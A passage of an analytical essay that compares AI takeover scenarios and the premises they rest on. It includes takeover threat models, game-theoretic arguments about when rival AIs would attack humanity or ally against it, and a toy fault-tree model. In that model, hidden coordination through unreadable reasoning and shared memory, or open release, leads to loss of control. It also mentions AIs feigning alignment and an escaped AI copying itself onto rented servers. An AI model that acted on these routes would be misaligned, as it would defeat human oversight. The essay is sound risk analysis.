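| What Failure Looks Like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | Strong | Low |
| Soft takeoff | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | A race in which one project pulls ahead | Too low to fix the leading AI in time |

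In the classic "brain in a box" story, one AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, AIs do more and more of society's work while pursuing targets such as fewer reported crimes, and people gradually lose control without any attack. In part 2, the AIs behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack gives them a chance to seize power. In the soft takeoff story by Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, many AIs already work throughout the economy when one of them buys extra hardware, improves itself and defeats the rest.

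Three variables with two settings each make eight combinations, and these stories cover seven. The missing one is a sudden takeover by several AIs with inner misalignment. If all the stories are plausible, takeover doesn't require a sudden jump, a single AI or one particular kind of misalignment.

The table can't show whether any of these settings makes takeover more likely, because Clarke and Martin picked only stories that end in takeover, so every combination has a density of 100%. Testing whether several AIs are safer than one would also require stories in which people keep control. The sample isn't exhaustive, either. In a survey of leading AI safety and governance researchers, the median respondent thought that brain in a box and the two parts of *What Failure Looks Like* would account for only half of all existential catastrophes from AI.

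### What a slower story has to assume instead

The follow-up's main finding was that writers trade one assumption for another. In a sudden takeover, nobody has time to respond, so the writer doesn't need to explain why people respond badly, but the AI has to be able to seize power starting from almost nothing. In a gradual takeover, the AIs already run factories and perhaps drones, so they can win with less ability, but the writer has to explain why people keep deploying them for years despite the warning signs. The usual explanation is competitive pressure.

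Someone who slowed down the events in a sudden takeover story and changed nothing else might find that people keep control, and conclude that the outcome depends on speed. But the same change might make no difference in a world with intense competition.

It is hard to say how much pressure is realistic. Countries have fought wars without using nuclear weapons that might have given them an advantage, which suggests people can hold back from a technology they know to be catastrophic. Climate change suggests the opposite, because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions still haven't stopped. Clarke and Martin think which analogy fits better depends on how long after the profits the damage appears, and on whether it hurts the companies responsible or everyone else.

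Ease of correction has an odder effect. If simple fixes always work, people end up with safe AI. If they never work, early accidents keep happening and may persuade people to stop. The worst case is in between, where alignment is "hackable until it isn't": fixes work on weak AIs, people become confident and hand over more power, and then the fixes fail on strong ones. As a rough illustration, let h be the chance that fixes work on weak AIs and, independently, the chance that they work on strong ones. The chance that they work at first and fail later is

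h × (1 − h),

which is 9% when h is 10%, 25% when h is 50%, and 9% again when h is 90%. An analyst who compared only the easy and hard extremes would find no difference and might drop a premise that matters a great deal. The illustration assumes that people do stop after early failures, which strong competition could prevent.

Clarke and Martin also invented four new stories by changing the settings. In Automated War, AIs pursue their operators' goals well but misjudge one another and commit to wars that nobody can call off. In Compounding Disasters, Clarke and Martin start by making the AIs very hard to correct, but then say that correction might be easy and that people are too overwhelmed by accidents to try it. If so, the story doesn't depend on how hard the AIs are to correct. All four stories end badly, as expected, because Clarke and Martin were looking for new kinds of takeover. The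 stories therefore add routes to disaster but don't show how common those routes are.

### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by AI researcher Andrew Critch, contains several versions of a story in which AI wipes out humanity although no single person or system causes it.

The first version begins with software that advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, utilities and materials trade mostly with one another, and robots take over the remaining jobs. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies harm consumers. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the factories and can't get past their defences. The companies keep producing until they have used up the farmland, drinking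 water and oxygen that people need.

Critch then changes who does what. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, whereas in the first, the companies abandon banks for digital currencies. Regulators also demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the strict ones give in. A fourth version, listed in the table as the Flash Economy, takes months instead of years. AI-run organisations trade in a new digital currency, and three of them eventually divide the Earth into sectors.

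People die out every time. Critch's explanation is that a process can continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Stopping one person from going may be harder than persuading the whole group to go elsewhere. Critch likewise thinks aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't be enough.

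Critch says that competitive pressure to produce is present in every version. At least three other premises also stay fixed: the companies' AIs end up with opaque goals that training has tuned for productive business, governments fall behind even in the version where they try harder, and companies and countries never agree to slow down. Since Critch varies the actors and the order of events but none of these premises, his stories support the claim that it doesn't matter which profession AI replaces first. They don't show that the ending would still happen with weaker competition or a better regulator.

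Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, suggested looking at market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. A more demanding set of variations would change these features.

In another of Critch's stories, two countries have systems that detect attacks, and one system malfunctions. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate on the machines' advice. Everyone dies in both versions, but the second ends that way only because the story assumes that the officers have orders to retaliate and follow them. Who carries out a step can matter if that person is free to refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false and did not report it as a real attack.

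### Is competition enough if each AI is aligned?

Critch's post started a long argument about whether competition is to blame. One commenter thought the stories described ordinary misalignment. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it would still compete and produce, but it would spend the proceeds on things the shareholders wanted and notice when they were running out of oxygen. An aligned AI chief executive could tell the board what was going wrong.

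Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might start out holding regular meetings with its AI chief executive to keep it on course, find that the meetings make the company slow, and tell it to carry on without them. Every board would prefer all of them to slow down, but none can afford to do it alone. He also pointed out that tiny imperfections can add up. If a company kept 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps, it would be left with

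0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

or practically nothing. That calculation needs the errors to build up in the same direction without anyone correcting them, which is a strong assumption about companies whose owners want to stay alive.

Much of the disagreement comes down to the cost of looking after people. The commenter thought it would be tiny even over cosmic timescales. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a real advantage early on. Suppose, for illustration, that one company doubles its output every month and a more careful one manages 10% fewer doublings. After a year the careless company is

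2¹² ÷ 2^10.8 ≈ 2.3

times as large. If care costs only 1% of the doublings, the gap is about 9%, which a modest tax or an agreement between companies could probably cancel out. So the size of this cost looks load-bearing, and none of the versions varies it.

### Three hundred million copies

The AIs in the Production Web belong to separate companies. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky looked instead at how many copies of a single model could exist. He argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them.

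Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do most human intellectual work remotely would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing used for training could then run the model for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

which is the same as 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once.

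If a company spent its whole budget on training, as readers objected it might, that would only delay the problem, because an AI that can do so much work would attract money for more chips, and computing keeps getting cheaper. The computing power needed to run each copy is a bigger uncertainty. If each copy had to think so long that it needed a hundred times as much, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million.

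Recent estimates make the scale look realistic, at least for narrow work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the number of tokens that OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. The resulting estimates range from 7 million to tens of millions of digital workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 7 million workers would become about 32 million in a year.

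AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Counting thinking speed alone, that equals 50 million people, or more than 800 million if the company used all its computing power this way.

Numbers alone aren't enough to defeat humanity, however. Karnofsky's thought experiment also assumes that the AIs, for some unexplained reason, coordinate to overthrow people. That is fair, since he was asking whether such an attack could succeed and left its likelihood for later. But it means his argument doesn't show that a large population of AIs is dangerous by itself. In a footnote, he suggests that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another, which explains how they would communicate but not why they would agree.

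Karnofsky takes the same approach to the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if all the AIs have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. Copies of one model might well meet that condition, because they start with the same weights. Whether models from different companies would meet it is less obvious, although similar training methods might give them similar goals.

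Karnofsky doesn't think keeping the number of copies low would solve the problem either. If there were few AIs and plenty of unused chips, an AI that escaped could rent servers, earn money and copy itself, much as Ånestrand's rogue AIs do. On this view, the conclusion depends on how much computing power an escaped AI could get rather than on the initial number of copies.

### Are many AIs safer than one?

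The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that humans would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, so humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome if a single AI is in charge. In a large population of AIs, about 10% would be on humans' side, and humans might survive by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

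The expected share of aligned AIs is 10% in both cases, so the argument depends on how much a friendly minority can achieve. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If people need only one aligned AI, they are much safer with 20 AIs than with one. But if they need a quarter of the AIs to be aligned, the chance of having at least five out of 20 is only about 4%, and they would be better off with a single AI. As with the three companies in Veld's rewrite, the benefit of having many AIs shrinks if developers copy one another's methods, and it mostly disappears if the AIs are copies of one model.

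Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that having many AIs could be worse for people if the AIs fought long wars, with humanity as a civilian casualty. They tentatively judge that several AIs would be safer on balance, but the rest of their paper doesn't depend on this view.

Most of the paper is about which outcome to expect. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI prepares to attack all its potential rivals as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence. A single AI wins if

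attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI is 15 days behind, and it needs 3 days to build a defence. It is ready on day 18, so both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, it has no chance. How long each AI takes to become powerful makes no difference in this model, because that time is the same for both and cancels out.

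They suspect that attacks will often be quicker than defences. When both sides have time to find only one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if it happens to find the same flaw as the attacker. They also think the lag could well be longer than the attack time. So although they tend to regard several AIs as safer, they give reasons to expect only one.

The number of surviving AIs therefore depends partly on how many days or months separate the developers, so anyone varying a scenario's premises can't choose it freely. OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months would leave plenty of time for an attack, while two companies a few days apart might both have AIs that can defend themselves.

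### Would rival AIs rebel too early?

A more hopeful argument is that rival AIs couldn't safely wait until they were strong enough to win. It assumes that most advanced AIs will want to use the whole world for their own, incompatible purposes. Every new AI is then a threat to the existing ones. Even an updated version of the same AI is a threat if its developer has changed its goals.

Let P be an AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now, and N the number of AIs that would then fight for control. If they are evenly matched, its chance of ending up in control is P ÷ N. Suppose P starts at 1% and there is one AI. If P doubles each year while N grows by half, then after three years the AI's chance is 8% ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.4%, so it gains by waiting. If P grows by half each year while N doubles, the chance falls to 3.4% ÷ 8 ≈ 0.4%, so the AI's best option is to attack immediately. The decision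 depends only on the two growth rates, so if N grows faster than P, even very weak AIs would keep making hopeless attacks, which would give people plenty of warning.

This objection would undermine stories such as part 2 of *What Failure Looks Like*, where many misaligned AIs wait for the right moment. The objection doesn't apply if one AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within months. It is also weak if advanced AI is so expensive that few rivals appear, or if AIs have limited goals and don't mind sharing.

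AIs with incompatible goals might also cooperate until they had beaten humanity. The argument's defence against this is a game in which two AIs each choose whether to attack the other or wait. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning. If only one attacks, its chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so their alliance collapses.

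But the gain from betraying a partner who waits is only one percentage point. If attacking first gave 49% instead of 51%, neither AI would have a reason to break an alliance that both expected to last. The result depends on a small difference between invented numbers. An enforceable deal could also reverse it. An AI that wanted red paperclips and one that wanted blue might agree to split the world 70 to 30 instead of fighting, much as the AIs in the AI Futures Project's 2026 rewrite divide space. Such a deal would face the enforcement problems Gatlen described, though its supporters hope AIs will be able to prove their intentions to one another in ways that people can't.

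### Copies, teams and networks

Karnofsky counts running copies, Critch counts companies, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AIs that pursue their own goals. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* are a huge population by Karnofsky's count but close to a single AI by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's, because they act together. A scenario needs to specify both the number of copies and the number of independent goals, because many copies with one goal are dangerous for the reason Karnofsky gives, while many independent goals might protect people.

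Research on teams of agents gives a reason to care how similar the copies are. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied teams of AI agents than from one superintelligence. Varied teams try more approaches and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Most doctors, for example, blamed stomach ulcers on acid for decades, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. A team can also give careful work to some members and risky ideas to others, while a single AI would struggle to do both.

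Their evidence comes from human science and from mathematical models of groups, and they think today's multi-agent systems still lack the right kind of variety. If they are right, 300 million copies of one model would contribute less to research than 300 million different experts, because the copies would tend to get stuck on the same problems. Developers could reduce this problem by giving copies different instructions and tools, or by mixing models, but that variety might also make it harder for the agents to unite against people. *AI 2027* assumes that Agent-4's copies are both excellent researchers and loyal to a common plan, and these two traits may conflict somewhat.

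The supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in METR's report communicated anyway, but that doesn't show whether agents from competing companies would cooperate, or do so against people. An experiment could test this by giving groups of agents a chance to gain from breaking a rule together. Some groups would be copies of one model, and others would mix models from several developers. The experimenters would vary whether the agents could exchange messages and whether an agent earned a reward for reporting the others.

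## Advanced AI: Possible Futures, a set of scenarios built from a grid

Clarke and Martin started with existing takeover stories and sorted them by their assumptions. Morphological analysis works in the opposite order. The analyst lists the uncertain factors and the values each can take, rules out self-contradictory combinations, and writes up a few of the rest as stories. This makes the analyst consider combinations that no writer has thought of.

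Multiplying together the number of values for each factor gives the number of combinations. Suppose the factors are how many developers lead (one, two or many), who has the best model's weights (only its developer, the developer and a thief, or everyone) and whether people can read the model's reasoning. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. A single clear leader is hard to reconcile with everyone having the best weights, and ruling out that pair removes two of the 18.

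Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and 25 give about 34 million. Nobody can read through that many, so analysts usually check pairs of values instead. Nine yes-or-no factors form 36 pairs, each with four pairs of values, which makes 144 checks. Each rejected pair of values rules out a quarter of the original combinations. Checking pairs misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined.

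### From 25 factors to ten endings

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used this method to write five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, then looked for a smaller set that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped factors that mattered mainly by influencing others, and factors that mostly followed from others. Nine yes-or-no questions remained:

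- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a way to align AIs too capable for people to judge their work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations?
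- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed to restrict dangerous AI?

This list covers how many developers lead and who holds the weights, but no other aspects of deployment architecture, such as the number of copies, shared memory or readable reasoning. The team dropped security against theft because the main effects of theft are to spread a model or help China catch up. That is reasonable, but it means the grid can't show what difference a theft makes.

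The Centre for Future Generations explains four rules that the team used to discard combinations:

- Unsolved alignment can't occur without automated AI research, because weaker AI makes misalignment less of a concern.
- An arms race can't occur without automated AI research either, because governments wouldn't see enough at stake.
- One developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while America is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement.
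- Powerful open-weight models always come with large-scale misuse.

Applying all four rules leaves 210 of the 512 combinations. The rule about leads removes combinations that are close to contradictory, but the other three are claims about how the world works or choices about what to study. The team admitted that powerful open models without large-scale misuse were plausible, but left them out because misuse was more relevant to policy. (The printed settings for this rule discard the cases with misuse instead, which is probably an error, since one of the endings is about such a case.) Under the rule about alignment, people can lose control to misaligned AI only in scenarios where AI research is automated. The team assumed this, perhaps correctly, before writing any stories.

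The team then discussed the 210 combinations and grouped them into about ten. For a close race between America and China, for example, it asked whether open weights or solved alignment would meaningfully change the story. If not, it moved those variations into other scenarios. The team therefore used its own judgement to decide whether a premise changes the story, which a systematic test is supposed to determine.

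Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, also commented on the drafts. They included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so any agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be. The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

### A decentralised scenario and a centralised one

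The team arranged the finished scenarios on two axes, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and says that neither has a precise definition. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which contains the full stories, describes centralised development as having a single dominant actor. Yet the Big AI scenario, about concentrated corporate power, has five leading American companies, three of them almost level. The Plateau is its decentralised counterpart, and progress is fairly gradual in both.

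In the Plateau, companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, tries one last training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the run disappoints. AI shares crash, but cheap open models remain available, people have time to adapt, and large organisations can defend themselves against rising cybercrime.

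In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later OmniAI releases the weights of a comparable model, with safeguards designed to survive retraining. A research collective removes the safeguards in December 2027. Hackers then use the model to attack companies and local governments. America, the EU and China ban the release of weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

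The ending depends on the training run. Both endings have several developers and open models, so decentralisation isn't enough by itself to cause mayhem. It still matters, because hackers couldn't have stripped the safeguards from OmniAI's model if the company had kept the weights private. Openness helps people when models are weak but harms them when models are strong, so averaging over the two cases could make openness look unimportant. METR's November estimate shows that the levelling-off predicted by late 2026 in the Plateau scenario hasn't happened.

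The two Big AI endings split over an American rule against powerful open models. In The Agent Economy, the rule applies only in the United States. The EU requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company, NimbusAI, trains one that can compete with the American models. Only one of the five American companies leaves Europe.

In Silicon Blackmail, the rule also applies to cloud providers abroad, and America threatens tighter controls on chip exports to enforce it. The EU responds with steeper fines and surprise audits, and two American companies suspend their European operations. The remaining three hint that they will leave too unless the EU weakens its regulations. The EU refuses, and within weeks American companies begin pausing their services. The Centre for Future Generations notes that big technology companies have already used threats like this as a bargaining tactic.

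Here, the outcome does seem to depend on concentration. The threat works because Europe has no good substitute, while in the other ending NimbusAI provides one. But this is almost true by definition, since a company has little leverage if its customers can easily replace it. Concentration also partly results from the story's events, because the reach of the American rule helps determine whether a European competitor can exist.

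### How much does centralisation matter to losing control?

People don't lose control to AI in any of those four endings. The other three scenarios involve greater dangers.

| Scenario | Main difference between the endings | More hopeful ending | Darker ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Whether alignment research succeeds | Researchers learn to detect deception, and a treaty licenses advanced AI | Models stop reasoning in readable text, and America and China begin to loosen their pause |
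| Arms race | Whether China blockades or invades Taiwan | A tense balance among three blocs | A war run largely by machines |
| Take-off | Whether the AIs are really aligned | AIs provide abundance and consult people about the future | Misaligned AIs take over and confine people to part of the Earth |

In Take-off, two companies are well ahead of their domestic rivals by 2028. Tens of thousands of agents do research for the two companies, communicating in a compressed form that people can't read. By 2030, smaller companies also have superintelligent models, and some powerful models have open weights. This all happens before the endings diverge, so the number of developers doesn't determine which ending occurs. The AIs turn out to have good goals in one ending and bad goals in the other.

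Deployment could still affect the outcome. Researchers at one company suspect that their models are only pretending to be aligned, but they can't find out whether they're right. If they had been able to read the agents' messages to each other, they might have found evidence in time. The Diplomacy endings come closer to testing whether readability matters, because in the darker one unreadable reasoning delays alignment research. But outside researchers in that ending also lack access to the best models, so unreadable reasoning isn't the only obstacle.

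The answer also depends on what counts as losing control. Even in the hopeful Take-off ending, AIs run an economy too complex for people to understand, and people increasingly feel that they are no longer in charge. If this counts, people lose control in both endings, and alignment affects only how well they live afterwards.

None of the five forks changes concentration while holding everything else fixed. Comparing whole scenarios doesn't isolate its effect either, because Big AI has not only fewer leading companies than the Plateau but also more reliable agents and more willing investors. The stories can only rule out some general claims. People lose control in Take-off even though many companies have superintelligent models, and they keep control in Big AI even though a few companies dominate. If both stories are plausible, people can lose control without a single dominant developer, and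 a concentrated industry isn't enough to make them lose it.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a similar grid. Development is much more concentrated in its own Take-Off scenario, but AIs with concealed goals again gain significant control over critical systems. Two groups of writers therefore found it plausible that misaligned AI would gain power, despite making quite different assumptions about concentration. This is some evidence that the danger doesn't depend on one market structure, though both groups drew on much the same public debate about AI risk.

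### Rating 15 million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, built a much larger grid and had experts rate its parts. It has 14 dimensions, four with four possible conditions and ten with three, which makes

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

There were too many scenarios for anyone to rate, so respondents rated each condition separately. One dimension of the grid was how widely advanced AI would spread. The researchers approached AI companies, universities, risk analysts and AI safety forums, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. A higher impact score means more disruption to society and security. Many people found impact harder to judge than likelihood.

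| How advanced AI spreads | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised: confined to one laboratory or government programme | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Multipolar: leading companies in several countries | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decentralised: widely available through open-source networks | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Respondents thus rated centralised AI as the most disruptive and least likely of the three possibilities. These figures are ratings rather than probabilities, and the three likelihoods add up to 1.53. They also date from 2022, when respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving within 20 years at 0.42, compared with 0.66 for 20 to 40 years.

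Kilian and colleagues scored two conditions together by averaging their likelihood ratings. Human-level AI was rated 0.51 and a competitive, fairly rapid transition 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. If these were probabilities, the pair's could be at most 0.51, because two things can't both happen more often than one of them does.

Averaging has a worse consequence for anyone looking for load-bearing premises. Replacing multipolar with centralised AI raises a pair's impact by

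(0.75 − 0.56) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.10,

whatever the other condition is. Centralisation therefore adds the same amount to the score whether governance is strong or weak. Even if every respondent believed that centralised AI was dangerous only under weak governance, the scores couldn't reflect it.

An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into groups with similar scores, and Kilian and colleagues developed the groups into four futures. Centralised AI appears in the future called Emergence, along with a sudden jump in capability and an arms race. All three had high impact ratings, so finding them together doesn't show that respondents thought one would lead to another. None of the four futures combines centralised AI with slow progress, so this much larger grid produced no scenario like Big AI.

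The consistency check doesn't seem to have removed much either. The conditions in the study's appendix can form only 981 pairs across different dimensions, fewer than the 1,120 that Kilian and colleagues kept. Some participants objected that the dimensions overlapped. Kilian and colleagues told them to rate each condition independently and planned to examine the connections afterwards through correlations between the ratings. But if people who expect an arms race also tend to expect weak safety standards, that correlation describes their opinions and doesn't show that one condition causes the other.

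### People supply the consequences

A grid makes a set of scenarios easier to criticise. Readers can see that the Centre for Future Generations left out a scenario in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, and can ask for one. A single narrative doesn't show which alternatives its writers rejected.

But unlike the computed climate ensembles, a grid contains no model that works out what each combination leads to, so someone has to write each outcome. Ten endings cover few of the 210 remaining combinations. Calculating coverage or density from those endings would be meaningless because the team chose them to be distinct and useful. The Government Office for Science chose its original scenarios in a similar way. Its five uncertainties, each with two extremes, gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse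 and informative.

Some methods make the consistency checks more systematic. *Polyscene* (2026) describes cross-impact balance analysis, in which analysts estimate how each value of a factor influences the values of the others, and keep only the combinations whose scores are consistent. They can then change one estimate and see which combinations remain consistent. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes having AI systems play the experts, which makes the exercise easier to repeat and records the reasons for each judgement. However, simulated experts might make the same mistakes every time, and a consistent set of assumptions can still lead to more than one outcome.

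One way to test the consequences of a combination would be to give it to several writers and see whether they independently reach the same ending. They might well disagree, as happened when the Centre for Future Generations' team assumed that its arms race scenario would lead to war and outside experts argued that the same rivalry could settle into a lasting standoff.

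## A worked test: five premises and 32 futures

In those grids, people decided how each combination would end. A computer model instead applies the same rule to every combination. A toy example with five yes-or-no premises is enough to show what this can reveal. Its rule is invented, so its results are not forecasts.

### Two routes to losing control

All five premises are true of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* when the committee votes:

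- The AI has hostile goals, meaning it would take control from people if it could.
- People can't read its reasoning.
- Its copies share memory.
- One developer has a clear lead.
- Developers use their best models only in-house.

Suppose people lose control if the AI's goals are hostile and at least one of two routes is open. The concealment route needs unreadable reasoning and shared memory, which together let the copies coordinate a plan that nobody notices. The release route needs a public release and no clear leader, so that hostile AIs are running in too many places for any one decision to stop them. In short,

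loss = hostile goals AND [(unreadable AND shared memory) OR (no clear leader AND released)].

Engineers would recognise this as a small fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes through ANDs and ORs.

Five yes-or-no premises make 2⁵ = 32 futures. People keep control in all 16 futures without hostile goals. The table covers the other 16.

| With hostile goals | Leader, in-house | Leader, released | No leader, in-house | No leader, released |
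|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable, shared memory | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Unreadable, separate memories | Control | Control | Control | Loss |
| Readable, shared memory | Control | Control | Control | Loss |
| Readable, separate memories | Control | Control | Control | Loss |

People lose control in 7 of the 32 futures.

### What a one-at-a-time test misses

The original story is in the top left corner of the table. Changing the AI's goals, making its reasoning readable or separating the copies' memories would each prevent the loss. Removing the clear leader or releasing the model would make no difference. Someone who tested only these five changes would conclude that having a clear leader and keeping the model in-house don't matter.

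Across all 32 futures, however, the four architecture premises matter equally. People lose control in 5 of the 16 futures with unreadable reasoning and 2 of the 16 with readable reasoning. The counts are also 5 and 2 for shared and separate memories, for futures without and with a clear leader, and for futures with and without a release.

The two tests disagree because the effect of changing one premise depends on the others. Making the reasoning readable prevents the loss in the original scenario, but the loss still occurs if developers also release their models and nobody has a clear lead. A one-at-a-time test doesn't cover that future because it differs from the original in three premises.

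The result also depends on which story the test starts from. If it starts in the bottom right corner, where several equally advanced companies release readable AIs to the public, a clear leader or in-house use would prevent the loss, while the copies' reasoning and memory would make no difference. In the top right corner, where both routes are open, no single change to the architecture helps. Of the seven losing futures, three lead to the same answer as the original story, three lead to the opposite answer, and one suggests that architecture doesn't matter at all.

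### Describing the losses

Scenario discovery would look for a short description of the seven losses. Three candidates stand out.

| Description | Futures inside | Losses inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile goals | 16 | 7 | 7/7 = 100% | 7/16 ≈ 44% |
| Hostile goals, unreadable reasoning, shared memory | 4 | 4 | 4/7 ≈ 57% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Hostile goals, no clear leader, release | 4 | 4 | 4/7 ≈ 57% | 4/4 = 100% |

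Hostile goals are necessary for a loss but not sufficient. Each of the two longer descriptions is sufficient but covers only four of the seven losses. The two overlap in one future, the top right corner, so together they cover all seven.

PRIM, the peeling algorithm from the biofuel study, would start by discarding the futures without hostile goals. The next cut would be a four-way tie, because requiring any one of unreadable reasoning, shared memory, no clear leader or a release would leave 5 losses among 8 futures. Choosing unreadable reasoning would then lead to the concealment route, while choosing no clear leader would lead to the release route. Either way, an analyst who stopped after one box would miss the other route to disaster, so it is worth searching the remaining futures for a second box.

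Hostile goals have 100% coverage only because the rule requires them. Stix and colleagues argued that a malfunction in a system without hostile goals could also cause a loss of control. Adding that route to the rule would lower the coverage.

### Changing the rule

The same is true of every number in the example. If the release route is removed from the rule, only four of the 32 futures end in loss, and neither the leader nor in-house use affects the outcome in any of them. Varying only the five premises can't reveal this, so an analyst should treat the rule as a premise and vary it too.

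People disagree about what the rule should be. Veld expects an earlier public release to reduce the danger, because more people would see what the models can do. In *AI 2027*, millions of people use a cheaper version of Agent-3 without anyone discovering that Agent-3 is misaligned. The table includes two rules under which release exposes a concealed plan in time.

| Rule | Futures lost | Lost if released / in-house | Lost if no leader / leader | Single changes that save the original story |
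|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 7 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | Goals, reasoning, memory |
| Concealment route only | 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | Goals, reasoning, memory |
| Concealment route only, and release exposes the plan | 2 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Goals, reasoning, memory, release |
| Both routes, but release closes the concealment route | 6 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 | Goals, reasoning, memory, release |

Releasing the model can increase losses, reduce them or make no difference, depending on the rule. Under the last rule, release reduces losses from one to none when there is a clear leader but increases them from one to four when there isn't. Someone who tested only the original story would recommend release, even though it doubles the number of losses overall.

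### Counts are not probabilities

Seven losses out of 32 is about 22%, but that isn't the chance of losing control. It would be the chance only if each premise were as likely as a coin toss and independent of the others. If the premises are independent but not equally likely, the chance under the original rule is

P(loss) = g × (a + b − ab),

where g is the chance of hostile goals, a is the chance that the concealment route is open, and b is the chance that the release route is open.

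Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of hostile goals at 50%. Ana thinks AIs will probably share memory (80%) but probably won't have unreadable reasoning (20%), so a is 16%. She also expects a close race (70%) and public releases (90%), so b is 63%. Ben gives unreadable reasoning and shared memory an 80% chance each, so a is 64%. He doubts there will be a close race (10%) or public releases (20%), so b is 2%.

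Ana's overall estimate of the chance of losing control is 34%, and Ben's is 32%. Guaranteeing readable reasoning would lower Ana's estimate only to about 32%, but it would lower Ben's to 1%. They could easily miss this disagreement if they compared only their overall estimates, which is a good reason to also ask people which premises their estimates depend on.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Lifland expects a closer race to narrow the gap between in-house and public models, so the two conditions for the release route would tend to occur together. If each had a 50% chance and they always occurred together, that route would be open half the time instead of a quarter.

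### What a company could choose

A company can't choose whether it has close rivals, and it may not know whether its AI's goals are hostile. But it can influence the other three premises. Lempert and colleagues' 2003 book similarly distinguishes uncertainties, which are outside a decision-maker's control, from policy levers.

Suppose every company makes the same choices. Three yes-or-no choices make eight policies, and each policy faces four possible circumstances. Under the original rule, three policies never lead to a loss: using the model only in-house with readable reasoning, with separate memories, or with both. They also never lead to a loss under the other three rules, so this result is more robust than any of the counts.

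This result doesn't show that companies should keep their models in-house. Under the four rules, people never lose control of a readable model inside a company, so the policies were bound to pass. The example also counts only loss of control to AI. Keeping powerful models in-house could help a few people gain too much power, and an analysis that also measured this might favour release.

### What a serious model would need

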